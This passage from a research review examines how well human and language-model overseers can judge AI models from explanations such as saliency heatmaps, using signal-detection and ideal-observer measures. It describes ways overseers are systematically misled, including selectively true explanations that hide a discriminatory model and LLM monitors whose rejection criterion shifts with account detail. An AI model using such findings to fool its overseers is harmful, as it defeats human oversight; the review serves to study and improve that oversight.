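An efficiency of 1% would be very low for a visual task. In *Discrimination tasks in simulated low-dose CT noise*, Abbey, Samuelson and colleagues (2023) asked six people without medical training which of two simulated lung scans showed a malignant lesion, based on a slight difference in the lesion's size, edge or interior. After practice, each person made 2,000 judgements in each of 24 conditions, with the difficulty set so that they would be right about 80% of the time. Their average efficiency was between 10% and 40%, which means an ideal observer would have been right in 91% to nearly 100% of the same trials. Abbey and colleagues consider this low compared with tasks that only require detecting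 or locating something. *Evidence for a Global Sampling Process in Extraction of Summary Statistics* cites efficiencies of up to about 50% for other perceptual decisions. But the people in the lung experiment had practised and knew what to look for, which may not be true of an auditor.

### A trained classifier as a stand-in

Abbey and colleagues could calculate their ideal observer exactly because they had generated the noise in the images. Nobody has such a formula for heatmaps, so researchers have to train a classifier. The classifier may miss some of the information, so its score is only a lower bound on the ideal. In the invented example, people's true efficiency could therefore be well below 1%. A score of 50% doesn't prove that the information is missing, because a better classifier might find it.

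In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) used stand-ins of this kind to decide which explanations were worth testing on people. They trained a program on the information people would see, together with the right answers, and scored it on new cases. Crowd workers then did two of the same tasks, with 20 workers for each kind of explanation. Each worker answered 15 questions with feedback and 15 without.

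The explanations were importance scores for tables of data, not heatmaps of photographs. Some came from LIME and others from SHAP, which credits each input with a share of the model's output. One task was to say whether a model's output would rise if a particular input went up. The other was to say whether the model's training data contained an error. Where there was an error, the average age replaced the real age for 10% of people with high incomes.

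| Task | Explanation | Trained program | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of raising an input | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| Effect of raising an input | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| Effect of raising an input | None | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Error in the training data | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| Error in the training data | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| Error in the training data | None | 67.3% | 40.7% |

In the first task, LIME's scores contained almost all the information needed, but people used about 3% of it. Chen and colleagues believe that many workers learned to read the scores and others didn't. SHAP barely helped even the program, so training people to read it would have helped little. In the data-error task, SHAP helped the program more than LIME did. The same kind of explanation can therefore contain the answer to one question about a model but not to another.

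Chen and colleagues treat the scores near 41% as guessing. But those scores are below 50% by more than their margins of error, so some workers may have followed a mistaken rule.

The program also detected the data error more often when it had more SHAP explanations: 63.2% of the time with one, 84% with ten, and 99.8% with a hundred. This is close to what the square-root rule predicts, since ten times as many cues should raise 63.2% to about 86%. Participants in the face-recognition experiment saw one heatmap per model in each comparison. A hundred heatmaps might contain enough information to tell the models apart even if one does not.

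The classifier must work from the finished picture to be compared fairly with people, because the numbers behind a heatmap may include signs that the display leaves out. Researchers also have to test it on networks that were not used in its training. Otherwise it may learn to recognise two particular networks by their quirks without learning anything about bias. The classifier is also trained on many labelled examples, which participants rarely get, so people with a low efficiency may see the relevant cue but not know what it means.

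### Maps that barely depend on the model

Adebayo and colleagues used what they called sanity checks, randomising a network's weights or its training labels, to test for an extreme case of information missing from an explanation. Guided Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation both failed these checks. Guided Grad-CAM had received the highest ratings when Selvaraju and colleagues asked people to compare two networks.

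Adebayo and colleagues compared such maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a photograph without using a network. The pictures looked very similar. Outlines often coincide with the object a sensible model would use, so a viewer can easily find them convincing.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of images could produce this result. In a picture of one handwritten digit on a blank background, the digit is the only thing to mark, so the correct map for a trained network may resemble the map for an untrained one. They designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, they combined two small photographs from different groups of objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first group. Guided Backpropagation marked just the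 espresso for the trained network and both objects for the untrained one.

Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the sanity checks give no reason to prefer plain gradient maps to Guided Backpropagation. Their example maps suggest that Guided Backpropagation can show when a network uses a different object, but it may not show when two networks use the same object differently. A face-recognition audit is more like the digits example than the espresso example, because both networks use the same face.

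Researchers still run the checks on new methods. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that SplitLRP, a relative of the auditor's LRP, produced nearly the same maps before and after randomisation, with correlations of about 0.99 and 1.00 on two measures. In *Playing the network backward* (2026), plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps resembled their originals least after randomisation on convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, but the paper adds that this doesn't make them faithful. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) similarly notes that a method can pass the checks and still be uninformative for a practical task.

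Passing is an especially weak requirement for a method used in audits, because a network that has lost everything it learned differs far more from the original than a biased network does from a fair one.

The similarity scores are also a poor measure of whether information is missing from the maps. Two sets of maps with a correlation of 0.99 would be perfectly distinguishable if one patch were always slightly brighter in one set. A correlation near zero wouldn't help a viewer tell a fair network from an unfair one if the maps of two fair networks differed just as much. Training a classifier to tell the maps apart would test more directly whether they contain the difference.

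### Equally accurate models

A Rashomon set is a group of models that make similar predictions but may reach them in different ways. Explanations should be most useful for choosing among such models, because accuracy can't separate them.

*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) argues that some common ways of scoring explanations hide differences between models. These scores compare an explanation with a fixed "correct" one. For example, one model might add up two inputs with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and another might use weights of 0.5 and 0.3. Several standard scores check only whether an explanation gives the inputs the right signs and puts them in the right order, so the same explanation would get full marks for both models.

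Researchers often rate an explanation map for a photograph as good if it marks the right object, whether or not the model used that object. For example, a map that marked the train would score well even if the network recognised trains by the rails. If developers use such scores to choose explanation methods, they may choose ones that leave out the difference between models that overseers are meant to see.

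Rawal and colleagues propose a score called AXE. It takes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest, finds the cases in the data that are most similar on those inputs, and checks whether their outputs predict the model's output for the case being explained. In ten tests with models built to hide their use of race or gender, AXE always rated the correct explanation highest, while two scores based on altering the inputs were wrong half the time. The tests used only tables of data and involved no people. A high AXE score means that an explanation fits its model, but a person reading the explanation might still be unable to tell that model from another.

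### Visible differences that don't answer the question

Explanations can also differ in ways that have little to do with how well the models work. For their study of image authenticity, Re Depaolini and Hasson trained ten copies of each of six networks. Grad-CAM maps from copies of the same network were very similar, with average correlations between 0.78 and 0.99. Maps from different networks agreed much less, and agreement was near zero for most pairs when the maps were made by masking small squares of the image. A classifier could probably learn to recognise which network produced a map.

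That would reveal little about the network's predictions. For two copies of DenseNet161, the brightest 5% of the maps shared on average only 41% of their combined area, compared with 81% for copies of VGG16. Yet the predictions of the DenseNet161 copies agreed more closely (a correlation of 0.90, against 0.84 for VGG16). Copies of the same design are similar partly because Re Depaolini and Hasson retrained only the last part of each network and kept the rest fixed. Fully retrained copies might differ more.

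One classifier might identify which network produced a map nearly 100% of the time, while another picks the network that predicts better only 50% of the time. Only the score on the question the auditor has to answer belongs in the efficiency formula, because otherwise researchers would blame people for missing information that the maps didn't contain.

### How correct does an explanation have to be?

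An explanation can also be partly right. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied how correct the explanations were in an experiment with 200 people recruited online. Participants saw a jagged line and predicted whether an AI would put it in class A or class B. Lines in class A contained a particular peak, and those in class B a particular valley. The rest of the line varied randomly, with peaks and valleys of a similar size, so people needed a heatmap to know where to look. The researchers simulated the AI, so they knew exactly which stretch of the line mattered.

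Baer and colleagues showed one group heatmaps centred on the right stretch. For the other groups, they shifted the heatmap sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it still covered that stretch. Participants made 20 predictions with feedback and then 20 without. On the last 20, where guessing would give 50%, they averaged 69.0% accuracy with fully correct heatmaps, 62.5% at 85% correctness, 54.4% at 70% and 52.5% at 55%.

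| Change in correctness | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% to 85% | −6.6 | −14.8 to +1.7 | Inconclusive |
| 85% to 70% | −8.1 | −14.2 to −1.9 | Accuracy fell |
| 70% to 55% | −1.9 | −7.0 to +3.2 | No fall detected, and one of 10 points or more ruled out |
| 100% to 70% | −14.6 | −22.2 to −7.0 | Accuracy fell |
| 100% to 55% | −16.5 | −24.0 to −9.0 | Accuracy fell |

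Baer and colleagues suggest a threshold between 100% and 70% correctness, below which further errors make no difference. A steady decline would fit the results about as well, because the first two drops in accuracy are similar in size, and at 70% correctness accuracy was already so close to chance that it had little room to fall.

Participants were split in ways the averages don't show. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of 51 participants got at least 80% of their predictions right, while many others stayed near 50%. When the heatmaps were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 75% right. Errors in the heatmaps mainly reduced the number of people who could predict the AI well.

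Even the correct heatmap showed only where to look, and people had to notice for themselves whether the line had a peak or a valley there. When the researchers asked what pattern the AI used, 23 of the 200 people described only the heatmap, not the line.

Baer and colleagues say they can't tell whether the worst heatmaps carried no usable information or drew attention away from the right place. A rough ideal-observer calculation from their published settings favours the second explanation. It assumes that the line's random steps follow a normal distribution and that the peak rises and falls in straight lines. An ideal observer who knew the peak's exact position would be right about 99% of the time. One who knew only that the heatmap was off by a set distance to the left or right would still be right at least 90% of the time at every level.

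On those assumptions, people's efficiency was about 4% with correct heatmaps and below 1% at 70% and 55% correctness. But the participants did not know the heatmaps were misplaced, and 20 practice trials may have been too few for them to find out.

### Separating absent information from unread information

A recent study of the Turing test, in which a person tries to tell a machine's writing from a human's, offers a fuller method. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) use "failure of encoding" for cases where the writing contains no clue to its source, and "failure of readout" for cases where the reader doesn't use a clue that is there. They showed each of 3,824 people one pair of answers to a question about a short story, one written by a person and the other by OpenAI's GPT-4 or GPT-5, and asked them to pick out either the human's answer or the AI's.

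To measure encoding, the researchers described each answer by 12 features, such as length, punctuation and typing errors. They then trained a classifier on the differences within each pair. It was right 98.3% of the time for GPT-4 and 92.5% for GPT-5.

People did much worse, particularly with GPT-5. Their d′ was 0.77 when they looked for the AI's answer and 0.27 when they looked for the human's, or about 65% and 55% correct. The classifier's 92.5% corresponds to a d′ of 2.88, which gives people efficiencies of roughly 7% and 1%. The 1% is close to the efficiency in the invented heatmap example. GPT-5 had an efficiency of about 50% when it did the same task as a reader. All these figures are rough and probably too low, because the researchers calculated d′ from only eight judgements per pair, and with so few, the usual correction for perfect scores lowers high values.

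To measure readout, Zhao and colleagues used the same features to predict which answer people would choose. This gave every feature two weights: e for how strongly it indicated the true source, and r for how strongly it influenced readers. They compared the two sets of weights with a measure called alignment:

alignment = Σ e·r / √(Σ e² · Σ r²)

Alignment runs from −1 to 1 and is negative if readers interpret the informative features backwards. A second measure, overlap, runs from 0 to 1. It ignores the signs of the weights, so it shows only whether readers rely on the informative features.

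GPT-4 clearly read the difference in length backwards. Its own answers were longer than the human ones, but it tended to pick the longer answer as the human's. Its overlap was 0.84, its alignment −0.76 and its d′ −1.11. People made a different mistake with GPT-5. They still gave substantial weight to length, although GPT-5's answers were no longer noticeably longer than the human ones, and they made little use of punctuation and typing errors.

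### Doing the same with heatmaps

For the face-recognition audit, researchers could measure features of each heatmap, such as how much of it is red, how sharp it is, and how much of the red falls on the eyes or the outline of the face. One classifier would use the differences between two heatmaps to predict which came from the fair network. Another would predict which one people chose. The combination of results would point to a remedy:

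| Result | Likely problem | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier can't identify the fair network | These features don't contain the information | Another explanation method |
| It can, but overlap is low | People look at the wrong features | Directing their attention |
| Overlap is high and alignment is negative | People read the right features backwards | Telling them what the features mean |
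| Both are high, but people still do badly | People apply a good rule inconsistently | Combining several judgements |

This could help explain why people favoured the model with the light-skinned pose bias. A negative alignment would confirm that they took a real difference to mean the opposite of what it did. If sharpness had a large weight in both pairings, a likely cause would be that people consistently prefer sharp maps, though they might also believe that a sharp map is a sign of a fair model.

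The analysis can only find differences in the features that researchers think to measure, so they should also train a classifier on the whole heatmap. If it can tell fair networks from biased ones and a classifier trained on the features cannot, the list of features is incomplete. Both classifiers would need heatmaps from many fair and many biased networks. Zhao and colleagues had about 120 pairs of texts for their 12 features, with 16 human judgements of each pair. A comparable study of heatmaps would mean training dozens of networks, which is expensive.

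## What systematically misleads people who read explanations?

Three kinds of error can push most overseers towards the same wrong answer, and each needs a different measurement to expose it:

| Error | What happens | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted criterion | The overseer accepts or flags too readily, whatever the map looks like | c, calculated from answers about both flawed and sound models |
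| Systematic preference | The overseer favours maps with a certain look, whichever model produced them | Forced choices in which the flawed model has the favoured look in some pairs and the sound model has it in others |
| Distorted reading | The overseer takes a value to be higher or lower than the one shown | Ratings of the same value in different surroundings |

A viewer's systematic preference can easily look like an inability to read the maps. Suppose a viewer can tell fair models from biased ones with a d′ of 0.5, but also treats an attractive map as a sign of fairness, worth another 0.8 on the same scale. The viewer then picks the fair model 82% of the time when it has the attractive map, but only 42% of the time when the biased model has it.

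An experiment with only the second kind of pair would give this viewer a d′ of −0.3. That is almost the same as in the face-recognition experiment, where people chose one of the biased models over the fair one in 58.1% of trials. An experiment with both kinds of pair would give values of 1.3 and −0.3, which average to the true 0.5. A shifted criterion can't explain the face-recognition result, because a forced choice involves no cut-off.

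### Comparing the map with one's own explanation

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose a theory of how people draw conclusions from saliency maps. It applies to a person who sees a photograph with a map and has to say which of two labels an AI gave the photograph. According to the theory, the person goes through four steps:

1. Before looking at the map, they expect the AI to choose the label they would choose themselves.
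2. For each label, they imagine which parts of the photograph they would mark to justify it.
3. They compare the AI's map with both imagined maps.
4. They shift their belief towards the label whose imagined map is more like the AI's.

The theory scores the similarity of two maps from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same pattern). It assumes that a map becomes exponentially less probable under a label as it becomes less similar to the map the person imagined for that label. If s₁ and s₂ are the similarities for the two labels, Bayes' rule then gives

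odds of label 1 after seeing the map = odds before × exp[λ(s₁ − s₂)]

λ is how strongly people respond to a difference in similarity. In one of the researchers' examples, people first expected the AI to see a toaster but correctly concluded from the map that it saw a quill. With invented numbers, suppose a person first gives "quill" a 20% chance. The map has a similarity of 0.7 to what they would mark for a quill and 0.3 to what they would mark for a toaster. If λ is 5, the chance of "quill" rises to 65%.

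Yang and colleagues tested the theory on 89 photographs, 59 of which the AI had misclassified. The starting odds came from 41 people who guessed the AI's label without seeing a map. The imagined maps came from other people, who outlined the regions they considered important for each label. The researchers then predicted the answers of 46 people who saw the AI's maps.

People without maps expected the AI to choose the true label 73% of the time. Maps made people's predictions about 14 percentage points more accurate when the AI was wrong and about 3 points less accurate when it was right. For 33 of the 89 photographs, people predicted the AI's label less accurately with the map than without it.

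The theory's predictions ranked the photographs in much the same order as people's actual accuracy did (Spearman's ρ = 0.86, where 1 would be perfect agreement). This overstates the evidence for the comparison between maps, because the theory starts from people's guesses without maps, and those guesses alone would predict some of the answers. The researchers also had not planned this test in advance. A planned test provides better evidence. When the researchers removed the comparison from the theory, its predictions became significantly worse (p = 0.006).

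Two other studies suggest that people favor explanations that look human. In a pilot study, *Minimalistic Explanations*, Schuessler and Weiß (2019) showed 20 people the parts of images that had supposedly decided a label. Trust ratings were 79% higher when a person had chosen the parts than when LIME had. In *A Turing Test for Transparency*, Biessmann and Treu (2021) asked crowd workers whether a person or a machine had produced the explanation for a text's label, and most could not tell. An overseer who can't tell may assume that a model reasons like a person because its explanation resembles a person's.

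### Maps that cover too much

In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) studied a simpler judgement, whether a saliency map captures the object in a photograph. They recruited 90 people, some online and some at a college, and showed each of them 60 photographs. For each photograph, participants saw nine versions of one Grad-CAM map, drawn with different settings, and selected all those that captured the object well. A third of the participants saw the maps as heatmaps, a third as contour lines, and a third as plain masks that either covered or revealed each part of the photograph.

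Some maps overestimated the object, covering at least 75% of it but with at most 25% of the highlighted area on it. Others underestimated the object, with at least 75% of the highlighted area on it but at most 25% of the object covered. People accepted an average of 3.59 of the nine versions when the map overestimated the object and 2.41 when it underestimated it. Zhao, Li and Berger conclude that people tolerate a map that marks too much as long as it covers the object.

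The instructions may have contributed to this, because two of their three criteria favoured coverage. The criteria were whether the highlighted regions covered the object, whether they covered its most characteristic parts and whether they were limited to the object.

People also accepted more versions of "binary-like" maps, in which most values are either very high or very low. This was clearest when the map overestimated the object. It may not be purely a preference for the binary-like look, because these maps change much less from one version to the next than maps with many intermediate values do. If one version of a binary-like map fits the object, most of the others will too. Showing people only one version of each map would test the preference better.

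People's leniency towards maps that mark too much is also a problem for Yang and colleagues' theory. Suppose a person would mark the whole object, while one map marks the object plus an area three times its size and another marks only a quarter of the object. If all the marked areas are equally bright, the theory's formula gives both maps a similarity of 0.5. The theory therefore predicts no difference between marking too much and marking too little. Either the formula leaves something out, or people judge differently when they ask whether a map captures an object than when they ask which label an AI chose.

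### When the biased model has the more natural map

Neither experiment asked people to choose the fairer of two models, but both suggest how people would choose. An auditor who looks at heatmaps of a face probably expects a sensible model to use features such as the eyes, nose and mouth. If the auditor reasons as Yang and colleagues propose, the model whose map is closer to this expectation will seem sounder. The results of Zhao, Li and Berger suggest that a solid patch covering the whole face will also seem better than a few small spots on it. If the biased model's map has either advantage, people will choose that model as the fairer one more than half the time.

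More heatmaps would then mislead an auditor further. If each one multiplies the odds in favour of the biased model by 1.4, an undecided auditor becomes 58% confident in the wrong model after one heatmap and 84% confident after five.

The same habit leads people to the right answer when a flaw makes the map look unnatural, as when it highlights the snow behind the wolves. But if the model uses both the wolf and the snow, the map highlights the wolf and too much around it, and people tend to forgive that kind of error.

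Researchers could test these predictions with Yang and colleagues' drawing method. One group would outline the parts of each face that they think a sound model should use. The researchers would then calculate which model's heatmap is closer to those outlines and check whether other people choose that model, both when it is the fair one and when it is the biased one.

### Misreading the values themselves

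People may also misjudge the importance that a map shows. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022), Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues showed 50 crowd workers 150 sentences each from online reviews. A deeper red behind a word supposedly meant that it had mattered more to a model that judged whether the review was positive. Workers rated how important one word in each sentence was to the model, from 1 to 7. The researchers had actually chosen the colours at random, so a worker who relied only on colour would rate long and short words of the same shade equally.

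They repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking model, and then with English reviews and real Integrated Gradients values. Five factors besides colour influenced the ratings in the original experiment:

| Factor | Effect in the original experiment | Also significant in |
|---|---|---|
| Word length | Higher ratings up to about eight letters, then lower | Both repeats |
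| Sentence length | Lower ratings in longer sentences | The German repeat |
| Place in the experiment | Higher ratings later on | The German repeat |
| Rank within the sentence | Lower ratings when other words had deeper colours | The Integrated Gradients repeat |
| Positive or negative meaning | Higher ratings for strongly positive or negative words | Neither |

These effects were small compared with that of colour. Going from no colour to full colour raised ratings by about five points, while the published graphs show a difference of at most about 0.4 of a point for each of the other factors. The exception was writing a word entirely in capitals in the German experiment, which had an effect of about one point, though with a wide margin of error. These figures are converted from the statistical model's continuous scale, on which one rating point spans about 2 units.

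Some of the distortion comes from how people perceive colour. Longer words have larger coloured backgrounds, which seems to make them look more important. When Schuff and colleagues showed the values as bars of equal width instead, word length no longer affected the ratings, but a word's rank within the sentence still did.

People's own opinions also affect how they read explanations, much as Yang and colleagues would expect. One worker rated a full stop with a red background only 3 because they could not see why a full stop would be important. A flawed model might well rely on something that seems irrelevant, so this habit could lead an overseer to discount the highlighting that reveals the flaw.

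*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the colour of one word changes how people read the next. It analysed how 64 people who saw random colours and 36 who saw SHAP values rated words in Wikipedia sentences.

With random colours, a strongly coloured neighbouring word usually made a word seem less important by contrast. The opposite happened when the neighbour was on the left and the two words formed a phrase. In "New York", for example, a deep red on "New" could make "York" seem more important. These effects were again much weaker than the effect of the word's own colour.

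The SHAP experiment supports only the general claim that neighbouring words affect how important a word seems, although Jacovi and colleagues consider it a confirmation. Neither effect of the left-hand neighbour was significant. The only significant effect came from right-hand neighbours within a phrase, the one case in which random colours had shown no effect. So it is too early to tell designers which neighbours distort a word's perceived importance, or in which direction.

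Several of these distortions should largely cancel out when an auditor compares two models on the same sentence, because both maps contain the same long words, capitals and strong opinions. They don't cancel for an overseer who has only one model. Even with two models, the effects of rank and neighbouring colours remain, because these can differ between the maps. If two models give a word the same value, but one gives much higher values to the rest of the sentence, the auditor may think that model relied less on the word than the other did.

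Both studies used text. A heatmap of a photograph also has large and small patches next to other colours, so similar distortions are likely, but the distortions could be quite different in size.

### Needing less evidence to say yes

In *HIVE*, people accepted about 60% of a network's wrong outputs, but the study had no group without explanations, so it could not show whether the explanations caused this. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) included such a group in an experiment with 290 people. Participants saw 16 words, some of them misleading, and judged whether several shared a given theme. The AI's advice was right 70% of the time.

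People had one of four kinds of help from the AI or none at all. In the "hypothesis-driven" version, they could explore the evidence for and against a theme, but the AI made no recommendation. Counting a "yes" as a hit when the theme was present and as a false alarm when it wasn't, Benk and Miller found the following changes in criterion:

| Help from the AI | Change in c compared with no AI |
|---|---|
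| Recommendation only | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with tools for exploring alternatives | −0.21 |
| Hypothesis-driven, with no recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

People with recommendations needed less evidence to say yes, but the type of help had no significant effect on accuracy or on d′, which measures how well people could tell whether a theme was present. This shift toward yes was largest in the group that also had explanations. The difference between −0.34 and −0.19 is probably more than chance, but that group also saw signs of how uncertain the AI was, so the explanations may not be the only cause.

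This shift, which Benk and Miller call a hidden bias, moves people closer to neutral. Without AI, they were very reluctant to say yes, with a baseline c of 1.16, and a change of −0.34 brings them to 0.82. For someone with a d′ of 1, that would raise the hit rate from 25% to 37% and the false-alarm rate from 5% to 9%. That may be an improvement in some settings, but if a "yes" means naming a suspect in a criminal case, nearly twice as many false accusations could be a serious problem.

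The finding that d′ stayed the same is less certain than the shift in the criterion c. Each person gave only ten answers during training and ten in the test, so individual estimates of d′ are very imprecise. Participants who knew more about this kind of task had a higher d′, but their criterion was no different. Benk and Miller take this to mean that experts are just as susceptible. That goes too far, because the experiment used lay participants and word puzzles, and professional auditors might respond differently to a recommendation about a model.

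### Language models as overseers

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also found a shifted criterion, but its overseers were five language models, not people. The models checked an AI assistant's restaurant recommendations against a list of requirements and customer reviews, and were supposed to reject any that broke a requirement. Some recommendations came with an account, at various levels of detail, of the steps the assistant claimed to have taken.

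The overseers rejected at least 99% of the wrong recommendations at every level of detail. But when the reviews didn't name the restaurant they described, the overseers also rejected 39% of the correct recommendations with no account and 60% with the most detailed one. The criterion moved from −0.94 to −1.58, so they needed less evidence to reject a recommendation. Two Anthropic models changed little, while an Alibaba model went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to 96%.

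The researchers report that d′ stayed roughly the same, at 2.42 with no account and 2.68 with the most detailed one. But with hit rates this close to 100%, d′ depends heavily on the usual correction for perfect scores, so the experiment could easily have missed a change. The rise in false alarms doesn't depend on that correction, so it is the firmer result.

Longer accounts made these models more suspicious, whereas recommendations made the people in Benk and Miller's experiment more willing to say yes. The tasks were too different to show that people and language models respond in opposite ways. An organisation that uses a language model to check another AI would need to measure that model's criterion directly rather than infer it from experiments on people.

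### Reassuring details about an unfair model

*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) tested how people respond to explanations that are accurate but don't help them judge a model. The researchers built a model that predicted that, among law graduates, every Black man would fail the bar exam and everyone else would pass. Because most graduates passed, the model was right 93.7% of the time, but predicting a pass for everyone would have been right 94.8% of the time.

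Each of the 83 participants reviewed eight candidates, along with the model's predictions, and judged whether each would pass. One group saw only the candidate's profile, the prediction and basic information about who had developed the model. A second group also saw accuracy figures. A third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of similar candidates.

People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. They also trusted the model more than those who saw the least. The group with the least information rated the model's racial fairness 3.9 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.8 in the other two groups. Ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics didn't differ significantly. Even in the group with the least information, only 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender,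 and nobody in any group worked out the model's rule.

Correll and colleagues chose the extra details to hide that the model failed every Black man. The profiles of similar candidates showed whether those people had really passed, not what the model had predicted for them. The researchers also left out any measure of how much the model relied on race and gender. The result shows that a selective explanation can mislead people even if every item in it is true, but it doesn't show that adding details at random would do the same.

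Higher agreement could mean that people needed less evidence to accept a prediction, or that the extra details made the model's discrimination harder to notice. The researchers didn't calculate d′ or c, and with only one model they couldn't tell which had happened. To find out, they would have to add the same kinds of detail to a model that doesn't discriminate and see whether people rated it as fairer too.

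## Do people know when they cannot see the difference?

An auditor who knows they can't tell two models apart can still avoid a mistake by declining to answer or by asking for each model's error rates on different groups of people. An auditor who is guessing but feels sure will do neither. Confidence also matters when several auditors decide together. *Measuring metacognitive performance* points out that groups decide best when their members report their certainty accurately.

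### Telling one's right answers from one's wrong ones

Metacognition is the ability to judge one's own thinking. Experimenters measure it by asking people how confident they are after each answer. They then compare how often people were highly confident when right and when wrong.

*How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) distinguishes two properties of confidence. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones, and metacognitive bias is how confident they are in general. Labarta and colleagues' crowd workers were 73% confident on average and right 51.4% of the time. That is a large bias, but the two averages don't show whether the workers were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. If they were, an organisation could still have benefited by acting only on the answers the workers were most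 confident in.

Putting the two high-confidence rates into the yes-no formula for d′ doesn't measure metacognitive sensitivity well, because the formula assumes two bell curves of equal spread, and the evidence behind right and wrong answers doesn't follow such curves. The result can change with how often overseers are highly confident, even if their self-knowledge stays the same. For example, suppose an overseer has a d′ of 1 and a neutral criterion, and judges their own answers as well as anyone could. The formula gives 0.56 if they are highly confident about two-thirds of their answers, but 0.75 if they are highly confident about only 7%.

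Fleming and Lau recommend a measure called meta-d′, which *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) defines as the d′ one would expect from the confidence ratings alone if an ideal observer had given them. In signal detection theory, the further the evidence lies from the overseer's cut-off in either direction, the more likely the answer is to be right. An overseer who judged their own answers perfectly would therefore be highly confident exactly when the evidence was far enough from the cut-off.

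In this example, a perfect judge and a more typical overseer both have a d′ of 1 and are right 69% of the time:

| | Perfect judge | Typical overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Highly confident when right | 45% | 45% |
| Highly confident when wrong | 22% | 33% |
| Accuracy of highly confident answers | 82% | 75% |
| Accuracy of other answers | 61% | 65% |

A perfect judge with a d′ of only 0.5 would also be highly confident about 45% of their right answers and 33% of their wrong ones, so the typical overseer's meta-d′ is 0.5. Dividing it by their actual d′ of 1 gives a metacognitive efficiency of 50%. (This ratio isn't squared, unlike the efficiency that compares a viewer with an ideal observer.) The last two rows show that if both people answer only when they are highly confident, the perfect judge gains 13 percentage points in accuracy and the typical overseer gains 6.

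In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) tested 17 measures of metacognition and found all of them valid, but many depended strongly on how well people did the task. Most also gave rather different results when the same people were tested again. Researchers can use these measures to compare groups on equally difficult tasks, but a single session would be a poor basis for certifying that a particular auditor knows their own limits.

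### When there is little to be confident about

Fleming and Lau point out that if a person's d′ is zero, their metacognitive sensitivity must be zero too. Their right answers are lucky guesses, and they have no evidence to tell them from the wrong ones. People who do slightly better than chance have a similar problem. Suppose auditors all have the same slight ability and pick the fairer of two models 52.8% of the time, as in one pairing of the face-recognition experiment. Even with perfect self-knowledge, they would be right only 56% of the time on the fifth of answers they were most confident about.

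It is therefore unsurprising that confidence in that experiment did not indicate which model was fair, and that workers in the caption experiment were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. Neither result shows that people are especially bad at judging their own answers. A few people may also see the difference even if the average does not show it, and their confidence might help to identify them.

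An overseer who is close to guessing needs to have low confidence in all of their answers. The overconfident workers in Labarta and colleagues' study failed to do this.

Confidence may be misleading when people take a difference to mean the opposite of what it does. In the other face-recognition pairing, people chose the fair model only 41.9% of the time. If they felt surest when the difference between the maps looked largest, the most confident fifth of their answers would be right only about 33% of the time. Telling auditors to answer only when they are sure would then make the audit worse.

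People may also feel sure for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* cites a study by Morrison and colleagues, who found from participants' comments that explanations could reassure people by supporting what they already thought, whether or not they were right.

### Feeling able to predict a system

Many studies of explanations use a questionnaire at the end instead of asking about each answer. One rating per person isn't enough to calculate meta-d′, but researchers can still check whether people who feel they understand a system predict it better, and whether ratings fall when the system becomes harder to predict.

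*Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) introduces a questionnaire to measure how predictable people find a system. People rate six statements from 1 to 7, such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give." In the first of two experiments, 200 people saw examples from one of five fictional systems that sorted coloured shapes into two classes. Some of the systems gave people fewer examples to learn from or treated identical shapes inconsistently. The ratings reflected these differences fairly well, and the system a person saw accounted for 25% of the variation in ratings.

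The second experiment used a real program that judged whether a restaurant review was positive by adding up scores for its words. Another 200 people each studied 20 of the program's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new sentences. For some groups, the researchers added random noise to the word scores, which made the program less consistent. Two of the example sentences appeared twice so that people could notice the inconsistency.

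Noise made people's predictions significantly worse, but their ratings of how predictable the program was did not fall significantly. Each of the two noisy groups had only 25 people, so a modest fall could have gone undetected. The result shows that people can overlook a system's unpredictability. These groups saw no explanations, so we can't tell whether explanations would have helped them notice it.

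Across all 200 people, the correlation between ratings and correct predictions was only 0.05 (95% interval about −0.09 to 0.19). However, Schuff and colleagues used a statistical model that allowed for curved relationships and adjusted for other factors, including trust, and found that higher ratings went with moderately better predictions, while people who trusted the program more predicted it less well. The ratings may therefore contain a little information about performance, but far too little to identify who can predict the program.

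People also rated the program as more predictable when explanations were shown as heatmaps rather than bar charts, although both displayed the same importance values. The type of display had no significant effect on their predictions.

Schuff and colleagues suggest that people were overconfident about the reviews because they could judge for themselves whether a sentence was positive, and mistook this for knowing what the program would do. They had no such opinion of their own about the coloured shapes. If this is right, overseers may be most prone to this mistake with familiar material such as faces.

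### Noticing that a system can't see colour

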